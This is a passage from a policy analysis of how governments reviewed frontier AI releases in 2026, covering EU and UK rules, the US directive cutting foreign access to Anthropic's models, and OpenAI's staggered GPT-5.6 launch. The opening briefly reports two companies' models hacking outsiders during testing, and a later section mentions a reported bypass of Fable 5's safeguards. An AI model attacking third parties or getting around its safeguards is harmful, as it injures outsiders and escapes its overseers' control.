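It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models at the time. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers had already contested the Act's scope in October. If the exemption applies, European law has much the same gap as Trump's order, which doesn't cover models that stay inside a company. If it doesn't, the Commission could examine how American companies run their experiments.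 That would bring regulation closer to development, where the race argument is stronger.

American officials have complained for some time that European enforcement singles out American companies. In January 2025 Trump called the EU's fines on technology companies "a form of taxation", according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 he threatened tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations discriminate against American companies. He made both statements before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

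Both companies facing the planned investigations disclosed that their models had hacked outsiders, which is a good reason to investigate them whatever their nationality. Someone could still repeat the complaint, since both are American, but there would be stronger evidence of discrimination if the Commission left alone a European or Chinese developer that had a similar incident.

### Britain's missing bill

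The UK government promised mandatory review and then did not introduce it. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party pledged in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The expected bill would have required companies to give their models to the government's AI institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*.

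*Computing* attributes the bill's repeated delays to fear of a backlash from the new American administration. Anonymous Labour sources told *The Guardian* in February 2025 that ministers were holding it back to please Trump's team. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* says the media explained the change as part of an effort to align with Washington and avoid tariffs.

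That same month, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI, which China and about 60 others had endorsed. This may not be further evidence of alignment, because the Law Gazette points out that the two governments apparently had opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that the statement did too little about global governance and national security, while Vance worried about too much regulation.

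Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected this focus.

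The change removed subjects that Trump's officials associated with censorship, nearly four months before they renamed the American institute on similar grounds. But Kyle also said that the British institute's work would not change, and it continued to test frontier models. However much or little Washington influenced the renaming, it harmed safety much less than the absence of the bill did, because only the bill would have given the institute a legal right to see models.

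The British government's wish to stay aligned with the United States explains less of its AI policy as time goes on. By June 2026 the Trump administration had its own review program, so a British testing law would have looked less like defiance. But IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* notes that the British government left an AI bill out of the legislative program it announced in May 2026. The government did not change course after Andy Burnham became prime minister.

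The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave other reasons. He said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and its copyright law already made training a frontier model illegal. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought he was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer, but that is not a ban on training. Narayan's point about infrastructure is also a weak reason not to pass a testing law, since the bill would mainly have covered models that foreign companies sell in Britain.

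On October 12 Narayan sounded more willing to act, promising to legislate "wherever necessary". But he also warned that openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to be an isolated island (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). This argument concerns whether one country's rules can work, and would hold even if nobody were racing. It is fairly strong for a model that anyone can download, but weaker for a closed one, because its developer may want British customers.

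Money and trade probably matter more in the British case than any race to build the best model. Kirkwood describes a technology agreement with the United States that came with £31 billion in promised investment from American companies. The talks broke down over farm products, digital taxes and online safety rules, not tests of frontier models. Ministers may have expected an AI bill to add to these disputes, but there is little public evidence that Washington objected to it.

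Even with alignment, the voluntary arrangement lets developers withhold models from the institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and that access resumed only after 17 days. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safety rules, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of power to stop a release.

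On November 30 Burnham called for an international agreement on keeping AI under human control and offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation. His government had also set aside another £500 million for a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The next day, Khan (2026) reported in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that the government still would not commit to new laws.

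### Who the rival is and what changed

Concern about competition seems to have been more effective at narrowing or postponing planned rules than at removing rules already in force. That may be partly because companies have less reason to fight a rule once they have paid to comply with it. The link between competition and each change in the table is an inference, and it is weakest for China.

| Government | Rival or outside pressure | What the argument probably changed | What it left alone |
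|---|---|---|---|
| China | The United States | Narrowed the 2023 draft and exempted research and internal use | Compulsory assessment and filing, with strict content control |
| European Union | The United States and China, with American pressure over trade | Delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months | Duties on the most powerful models and the Commission's power to enforce them |
| United Kingdom | No single rival; fear of losing American goodwill and investment | Delayed the bill that would have made testing compulsory | Voluntary testing and its public funding |

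## When review looks like state direction from abroad

Foreign governments and companies that rely on American AI models have to judge from the outside how far Washington controls the developers. Perceived state direction is the belief abroad that a government decides what a company releases, when and to whom, whether or not this is true. This belief matters to the debate over review because a developer could lose foreign customers over even a quick test if they took it as a sign of government control. The belief could also make allies reluctant to use American models to defend their banks and power grids.

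### Influence that falls short of direction

Governments often have weaker kinds of influence over a developer, which outsiders can mistake for direction.

| Relationship | What the government can do | Who decides about release |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Examine the model | The developer |
| Advice | Suggest repairs, a later date or a smaller release | The developer |
| Veto | Stop a release that the developer wants | The developer, unless the government refuses |
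| Ownership | Vote its shares and appoint directors | The managers, unless the owner steps in |
| Direction | Choose what comes out, when and for whom | The government |

The CAISI agreements provide for access and advice. Licensing would add the power to veto, but not the power to direct. A drug regulator, for example, can keep a medicine off the market but can't make a company develop one. Ownership doesn't reliably show who makes the decisions, because a government can own a company and let its managers run it, or own no shares and direct it by threatening to cancel contracts.

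People abroad confuse these relationships because they see the outcome of private talks but not the talks. Suppose a developer announces that, at the government's request, it will give a new model to 20 American customers first. The developer may have liked the idea, or it may have expected an order if it refused. The announcement would probably read the same either way, since a company under pressure has good reason to describe its cooperation as willing.

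Some invented numbers show how quickly suspicion can grow. A foreign official starts by giving a 20% chance that the American government directs releases, then learns that American officials are approving a developer's customers. This is 90% likely if the government directs releases and 30% likely if it merely gives advice. By Bayes' rule, the official's new estimate is

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

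The official's estimate has more than doubled from 20%, even though the evidence is quite compatible with mere advice. The estimate would have stayed at 20% if the official had instead seen Washington publish a rule that applied equally to all companies, provided such a rule was equally likely under state direction and under advice.

An official's conclusion depends heavily on their initial estimate. The same news about customers would move a trusting official from 5% to 14% and a suspicious one from 50% to 75%, so two allies can watch the same events, reason equally well and end up further apart than they began. A second list of approved customers adds little evidence if it results from the same agreement as the first, and an observer who gives both lists full weight is counting the same evidence twice.

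### The June 12 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Before the launch, Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards with the American government and the British AI Security Institute.

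Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a June 12 letter from the Commerce Department ordering the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The department acted after a report that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models covered by the order for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

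The directive was compulsory. Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned Anthropic of criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Fortune (2026) relayed Sacks's account that the administration had first asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. If Sacks is right, the administration turned its request into an order once Anthropic declined, which gives foreigners some reason to treat later requests as orders too.

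The department used a new legal basis to require Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models: it treated a foreigner's use of them over the internet as an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only a model's answers, never its weights or source code. The department could reply that someone who collects enough answers can distill the model, which means using them to train another model to imitate it.

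Few people outside the government had a chance to weigh these arguments first. The letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it on June 16. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). On June 18, members of Congress wrote to Lutnick about what they called "a significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Five days later, a customer with employees in Canada sued.

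Access came back in stages. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase he did not explain, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the export bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

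After the launch, the department restricted who could use the models but ordered no test, so this was not a pre-release review. It relied on export law, not the voluntary order of June 2.

An outsider could still struggle to see the difference, because testing came both before and after the directive. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the controls ended, that CAISI had tested its old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. The company also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help the examiners, and computing power for their tests. These commitments partly continued nearly two years of cooperation, as Anthropic said, but a foreign reader could reasonably wonder whether the company made them in exchange for getting the models back.

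Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks with Anthropic making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may have meant only that the safeguards now satisfied the department, but a customer in Paris or Seoul could easily take the sentence to mean that officials had adjusted the product to serve the United States.

### How allied governments responded

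Allied governments lost access to Mythos that they were already using or had just obtained. Institutions in about 15 countries had access through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access, received an offer in early June and lost it within days.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said on June 14, while visiting Ireland before a summit of the Group of Seven (G7) large advanced economies, that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that countries would be doing something wrong if they failed to diversify. Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, also report his remark that it is never good to have only one option. Carney's argument does not depend on American officials running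 Anthropic, since it would apply equally to a supplier that went bankrupt.

The European Commission objected to how the United States had treated its partners. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

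Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026) reports that another official told the *New York Post* that exempting an ally would be "completely illogical" given the purpose of the controls. If the worry was that any user could get around the safeguards, the official's objection was reasonable, since a British user could do so as easily as a Brazilian one, but the same reasoning applies to American users.

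At the summit, leaders discussed a plan to let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models as "trusted partners". Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, led talks on the idea, and that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman were among the participants.

These governments mostly seem to have understood what had happened. They responded to a restriction on access, and in the statements above, none of them objected to the US government testing models before release. Britain probably would not have asked the White House for a waiver if it had thought Anthropic could ignore the directive.

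Commentators were more inclined to treat the measures as one policy. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) discusses the voluntary order, the export directive and OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 as parts of a "shift towards ad hoc government control". In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, likewise describes the administration as moving in a few weeks from opposing regulation, to voluntary review, to "effectively shutting down the most advanced models". Neither piece claims that the measures are legally alike, but someone who reads about them as a single trend may well come to see voluntary testing as the first step toward a cutoff.

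### The "kill switch" fear

In France, politicians across the political spectrum responded in much the same way. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, called the directive a clear case of a "kill switch", a power to turn off another country's technology at will. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, talked of "a digital colony of the U.S." In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis collects these reactions and argues that the kill-switch interpretation is wrong.

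Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, relies mainly on the reported order of events. The administration first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users, including Americans. When the company refused, officials needed a law they could use at once, and he thinks export control was the only good candidate. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Export law regulates what foreigners receive and has little to do with domestic use, so a directive based on it had to single out foreigners. In the 1990s the government similarly restricted exports of strong encryption while leaving Americans free to use it.

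This explanation of the nationality rule is convincing, and Christakis does not use it to excuse the rule. He notes that the directive would have let an American criminal use the models while shutting out a French specialist protecting a hospital. He also criticizes the secrecy, the failure to warn allies, and a reported 90-minute ultimatum.

His evidence that Americans lost access too is weaker for the later part of the episode. From June 26, some American organizations had Mythos 5 back, and according to Chatham House every organization on the list was American. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when the controls ended four days later. This gap between American and allied access is weak evidence of a plan to harm Europe, since officials may have started with the organizations they knew best, but a European who feared a kill switch would have predicted it.

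Nick Reiners of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, agrees that the fears were overblown. He argues that if Washington wanted to coerce its allies, it had less self-destructive ways to do so than making its most profitable companies switch off their services (Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*). Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, emphasizes what the government had shown it could do. He compares American control of frontier models to Chinese control of magnets and Iranian control of the Strait of Hormuz (Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*).

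These views are compatible, because Christakis and Reiners mostly discuss intentions and Froman discusses capability. Capability probably matters more to a foreign hospital or bank, which would have lost access to the model on June 12 whatever Lutnick intended and can't be sure what the next commerce secretary will want.

It is much less clear how many customers left. Gordon quotes Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who expected companies and governments to explore models from elsewhere until they knew what criteria the US government was using. But Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. Price is an obvious reason, since a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, which would leave it just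 as exposed to American export law. Some buyers evidently thought the problem was with Anthropic rather than with American models in general.

### What Chinese companies and commentators said

The Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 a day after the directive (Davies, 2026, *What is GLM 5.2?*). It could not have built the model in a day, so the timing was partly luck, but the company took advantage of it by saying, in a statement Gordon quotes, that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30% on the next trading day.

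Zhipu's argument has some merit, because nobody can switch off a model that a customer has downloaded. But that doesn't show that Zhipu is independent of the Chinese government, which requires security assessments for many public AI services. Zhipu's independence may not matter to a customer who already has the weights, but it probably should matter to one who relies on updates.

Two weeks after the directive, the state-owned newspaper *China Daily* published an opinion article titled *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). It compared the measure to Cold War tactics, called it "both naive and futile" to restrict AI with old export rules, and criticized Washington's "tightening grip" on the technology. The contrast with Washington is convenient for China, which presents its own open models as a gift to the world. But Chinese users had lost very little,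 because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in China.

Official Chinese comment on American pre-release review is hard to find. The closest is a Ministry of Commerce statement on distillation, which denied that Chinese companies had copied American models and added that distillation was common in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the statement the government's first direct response to the accusations about Kimi K3. The statement gives little indication of whether Beijing regards American testing as a safety measure, a form of state control or a source of useful delay.

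### China's proposed export controls

Four months after the directive, China proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's draft of October 16 listed 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

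The American directive covered foreigners who used the models over the internet, but the Chinese draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A customer in Jakarta could therefore keep using a model that runs on computers in China. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. A new open model could still need a license, under a simplified procedure, so Zhipu might have to ask its government before publishing a successor to GLM-5.2. That would weaken its case against American restrictions.

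Beijing's procedure was in some ways better than Washington's. Beijing published a general list in draft, whereas the Commerce Department sent one company a confidential letter that took effect immediately. Until the final list takes effect, however, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

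Even so, many people abroad will probably see the Chinese draft as stronger evidence of state direction. The earlier arithmetic suggests that this is because they start with different estimates for the two countries. If an observer already gives an 80% chance that Beijing directs its developers, a published rule that is equally likely whether or not it does leaves the estimate at 80%. News that Chinese officials were approving customers would raise it to 92%. The same evidence about the United States would raise an estimate of 20% to only 43%. Different starting estimates are reasonable when two governments have different records, but an American who regards the Chinese license requirement as proof of state control should expect some Europeans to regard June 12 as proof of American state control.

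### Whether government testing can increase trust

Government involvement can make foreigners suspicious, but it can also reassure them. A foreign bank that wants to use a new model can't examine it with the safeguards removed, and it has good reason to discount the developer's assurances. A competent public examiner can test the model without safeguards and has less reason than the developer to exaggerate. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, proposes a related idea in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*. He wants the federal government to set benchmarks for AI security tools so that customers can choose based on performance they can verify.

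A review can persuade customers abroad only if they see the results and believe the examiner. CAISI rarely publishes results on particular American models, and foreigners may also doubt that it is testing on their behalf. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, observes that the American and British testing bodies have both moved from "safety" toward "security".

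The NSA's role in the classified testing makes this harder. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An ally might welcome that, but a company in a country the NSA spies on would be unlikely to see the agency's approval as a reason to trust the model. Testing is therefore more likely to increase trust when the examiner publishes its results and has no reason to exploit the flaws it finds.

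### Published criteria and equal treatment

Kerry recommends transparency, partly because of what he saw in government in 2013. That year Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked files about American surveillance. News reports wrongly claimed that the agency was tapping directly into the servers of American internet companies. President Obama then assured Americans that the program did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The government later declassified a large amount of material, and companies published figures showing that they received fairly few requests for data.

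These steps did not fully restore trust. Europe's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and a third is now before it. Surveillance of private messages is a more serious grievance than losing a product for 18 days, so distrust over AI may fade faster. But the case suggests that openness works better before a crisis than after one. Likewise, in the example with invented numbers, a published rule that is equally likely under direction and advice keeps an official's suspicion from rising above 20%, but it does not lower an estimate that has already reached 43%.

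Published criteria would still help foreign customers plan. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify capabilities of concern and list them in an existing export category, so that every developer would know the thresholds. Foreign customers could then judge in advance whether they were likely to lose access to a model. The administration has kept its review framework secret, so allies can't check whether it gives officials a say over foreign customers.

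Treating companies equally would remove another source of suspicion. The directive applied to a single developer that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Froman lists three explanations that were circulating in June: the safeguards, that dispute, and Anthropic's sharing of a model with a South Korean telecommunications company. Because the directive was a confidential letter to one company, outsiders had no good way to tell which explanation was right. Anthropic has asked for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would benefit Anthropic, but they would also help foreign governments distinguish safety policy from retaliation against a company.

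A rule could treat Anthropic, OpenAI and Google identically and still shut foreign customers out of all three, so the European Union has asked for guarantees of access. Reiners reports that Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, made this his main request when he went to Washington to sign an agreement on AI supply chains, but returned without a guarantee.

No government is likely to promise never to restrict a dangerous model, but one could plausibly promise to warn allies, explain its reasons to them in confidence, and let emergency restrictions expire after a fixed time unless renewed. Such a promise would have changed little on the first day of the June shutdown, but by the second day allied governments would have had something to tell their hospitals and banks.

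### Testing with allied institutes

Kerry also suggests that the United States review leading models for safety through the international network of safety institutes. American and British examiners have tested models together since 2024. A joint test gives an ally better evidence than an American announcement because the ally's own experts took part.

Suppose a government that directs releases has a 20% chance of letting an allied institute test a model early and publish its findings, while a government that only gives advice has a 60% chance. If the institute does test early and publish, the official whose estimate of state direction had risen to 43% would return to 20%. Joint testing would reverse that rise, which a neutral published rule could not do.

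An exclusive period of American access would have the opposite effect. Kerry was already hearing frustration from foreign diplomats in the spring because Project Glasswing was at first open only to American participants. If US agencies take 30 days and a British team then takes 20, either the launch waits 50 days or the British finish after the model is on sale. If both teams start together, they can finish within 30 days. Testing in parallel should appeal both to allies and to people who worry about delay.

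In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the British institute access, although comparable American organizations had it, according to a *Financial Times* report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain why, but the decision would fit Cavanaugh and Camilleri's account of a White House request to withhold new models until American agencies had reviewed them. British officials feared a wider turn toward protectionism.

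The evidence for a general policy is mixed. At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so if the White House asked every developer to wait, the request did not stop all British testing. The EU's cybersecurity agency also began testing Mythos 5 that month, after a long negotiation, but it still lacked the newer version.

The United States has a reasonable case for going first. Wider access makes theft more likely, and the classified parts of a test are hard to share. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, adds that if Washington sees its AI lead as a security asset, a British-led network of testers could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

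The theft argument is stronger for some allies than for others, and the United States could first share a model with an institute it has already worked with for two years, then extend access more widely. Excluding allies also carries security risks. Ferren points out that American bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, so the United States has its own reasons to want Japanese defenders to find flaws early. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, leaving it out means fewer people looking for dangers before launch.

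Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, draws a different lesson from the Mythos 5.1 case, arguing that an institute that depends on developers volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British testing law would give the institute a legal claim on developers, but it could not make an American company hand over a model that the US government had forbidden it to export. Britain would still need American cooperation to see the most sensitive models.

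## How release dates became a matter of policy

Two weeks after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, OpenAI staggered a launch at the White House's request, without an order. It gave its newest model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies on June 26, 2026, and released it to the public on July 9. Developers had previously set their own launch dates, mostly for commercial reasons, but officials now had a say in them. How much a review could help a rival depended partly on which release date it delayed.

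### The six dates in a release

The word "release" can refer to at least six events, which may be months apart.

| Event | Who gets the model | A rule or decision about this date |
|---|---|---|
| First use inside the company | The developer's staff | Anthropic's limit on employees' use of its newest model in November 2026 |
| Government access | Official examiners | CAISI's agreements with developers |
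| Access for selected partners | Chosen companies and institutions | The June order's review period of up to 30 days, which ends here |
| Paid access | Subscribers and business customers | Usually the developer's own commercial choice |
| General availability | Anyone in the countries the developer serves | China's security assessment and filing for public services |
| Publication of weights | Anyone, permanently | China's proposed license for exporting new open models |

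A rule about one date leaves the developer free to choose the others. The June order's 30-day period ends when partners get access, so the order doesn't limit earlier use inside the company or set how long the partner stage lasts. In Europe, the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes, so a company could use the model internally for a year first. A rule about general availability would leave a different gap, because a developer could sell a model to thousands of "selected" businesses and still call it unreleased.

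Anthropic treated several of these dates separately in November 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company postponed its newest model's public release by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and said it might wait longer. It also limited employees' use of the model and planned to try waiting two weeks before using frontier models to train their successors. The six-week delay mainly affects customers, while the other two measures could slow development of the next model. Someone who fears losing the lead to China therefore has more reason to worry about the two-week wait than the delayed release.

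Governments can also get access at different times. In September, for example, the British institute did not get early access to Mythos 5.1.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to American officials for about a month before the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company thought it might have to stagger the launch but did not expect the government to approve each customer. A software executive outside the company wrote that he had been testing the model "for months", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*.

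Two White House offices, led by national cyber director Sean Cairncross and Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

On June 24 Altman told employees that the limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported. He also spoke that day with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who advised against even a limited launch until other agencies had signed off, according to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*. Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz reported. The preview began on June 26.

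OpenAI gave its own account that day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Sol, the most capable of three GPT-5.6 models, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack. It had not produced a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" level of its internal risk scale. But the company acknowledged that such thresholds can't account for every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. This limitation is a fair argument for some extra caution.

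OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the "long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. The company said it had accepted the limit as a short-term step while it worked with officials on the framework the June order required.

CAISI did the testing, and OpenAI stationed technical experts in Washington to answer questions. After the general release on July 9, Altman said the company had made "many changes" following a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. He also called the government's technical abilities impressive. Without a public list of the changes, it is hard to judge how much the wait improved safety, or whether OpenAI could have made the same changes after the launch.

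### Whether OpenAI could have refused

Cybersecurity Dive noted that OpenAI was complying with a request, not a legally binding order. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also described the arrangement as voluntary. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. This sounds milder than "approving", the word used in Altman's memo, although both describe the same list of customers.

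The two sides disagreed again when the preview ended. A source told Axios on July 7 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right that the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, reportedly after Anthropic refused a request to do so itself, so launching GPT-5.6 over the government's objections would have been very risky for OpenAI. Altman had also publicly called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning open access that day. The preview therefore seems to have been mandatory in practice, though nobody can be sure what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

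OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had an easier review even though the company considered it more dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in computer security. Altman called the government's review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials had asked for no changes. The launch on September 3 still began with selected customers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). By then officials had finished their framework and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. Both may have helped, but two launches are too few to tell which mattered more.

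### Who gained and lost from 13 days

The 20 or so companies in the preview gained the most. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems before the public had it, and to do ordinary work before their competitors could. Thirteen days is probably enough to find many flaws but not to fix them all, since Project Glasswing's partners found that fixing flaws took longer than finding them.

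Defenders outside the group went without a useful tool for 13 days. This did not necessarily make them more vulnerable, because attackers had no public access to GPT-5.6 either. A hospital might have benefited without using the model, if one of the 20 companies made its software and fixed a flaw in it. But a small security firm got no such benefit and still had to deal with attackers who used other models.

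Competitors were free to launch models while GPT-5.6 was on hold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 during the wait, and its stronger Fable 5 returned on July 1, eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6. Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released updated models in the week of July 9. There is no public count of customers who switched. Fable 5 had itself been off the market for 18 days, so Anthropic gained little, if any, unfair advantage over the summer as a whole. Unfairness is more likely if officials treat companies differently under rules that aren't public.

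Foreign customers had less chance of early access. *What Should Be Done*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the preview as limited to a small set of American companies. A French bank waited as long as most American banks did, but it could not have been among the few companies admitted early. The customer approvals gave people abroad another reason to suspect state direction.

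People outside the United States have waited for American AI products before, often because of their own regulators. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research organization GovAI, found greater regulatory barriers in the EU than in Britain, probably because the EU enforces its data protection law more aggressively. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only ten months of the period studied.

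The public waited 13 more days for the model and gained whatever protection the additional testing provided. Most people lost little by waiting, because they could keep using OpenAI's previous model.

### Thirteen days, 30 days and 90 days

About six weeks passed between officials' first look at GPT-5.6 and its general release. Officials had spent about a month looking at the model when the preview began, though some of that month may have consisted of demonstrations and meetings, with little independent testing. The public waited another 13 days after partners got the model. That is less than half of the June order's 30 days and about a seventh of the 90 days in the leaked draft, but it understates the length of the review because the order's 30 days come before partners get a model.

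The longer periods would have mattered more in the contest with China. If OpenAI had first given officials the model on June 26 and they had used all 30 days, partners would have received it on July 26, ten days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. With the draft's 90 days, partners would have waited until September 24, three weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

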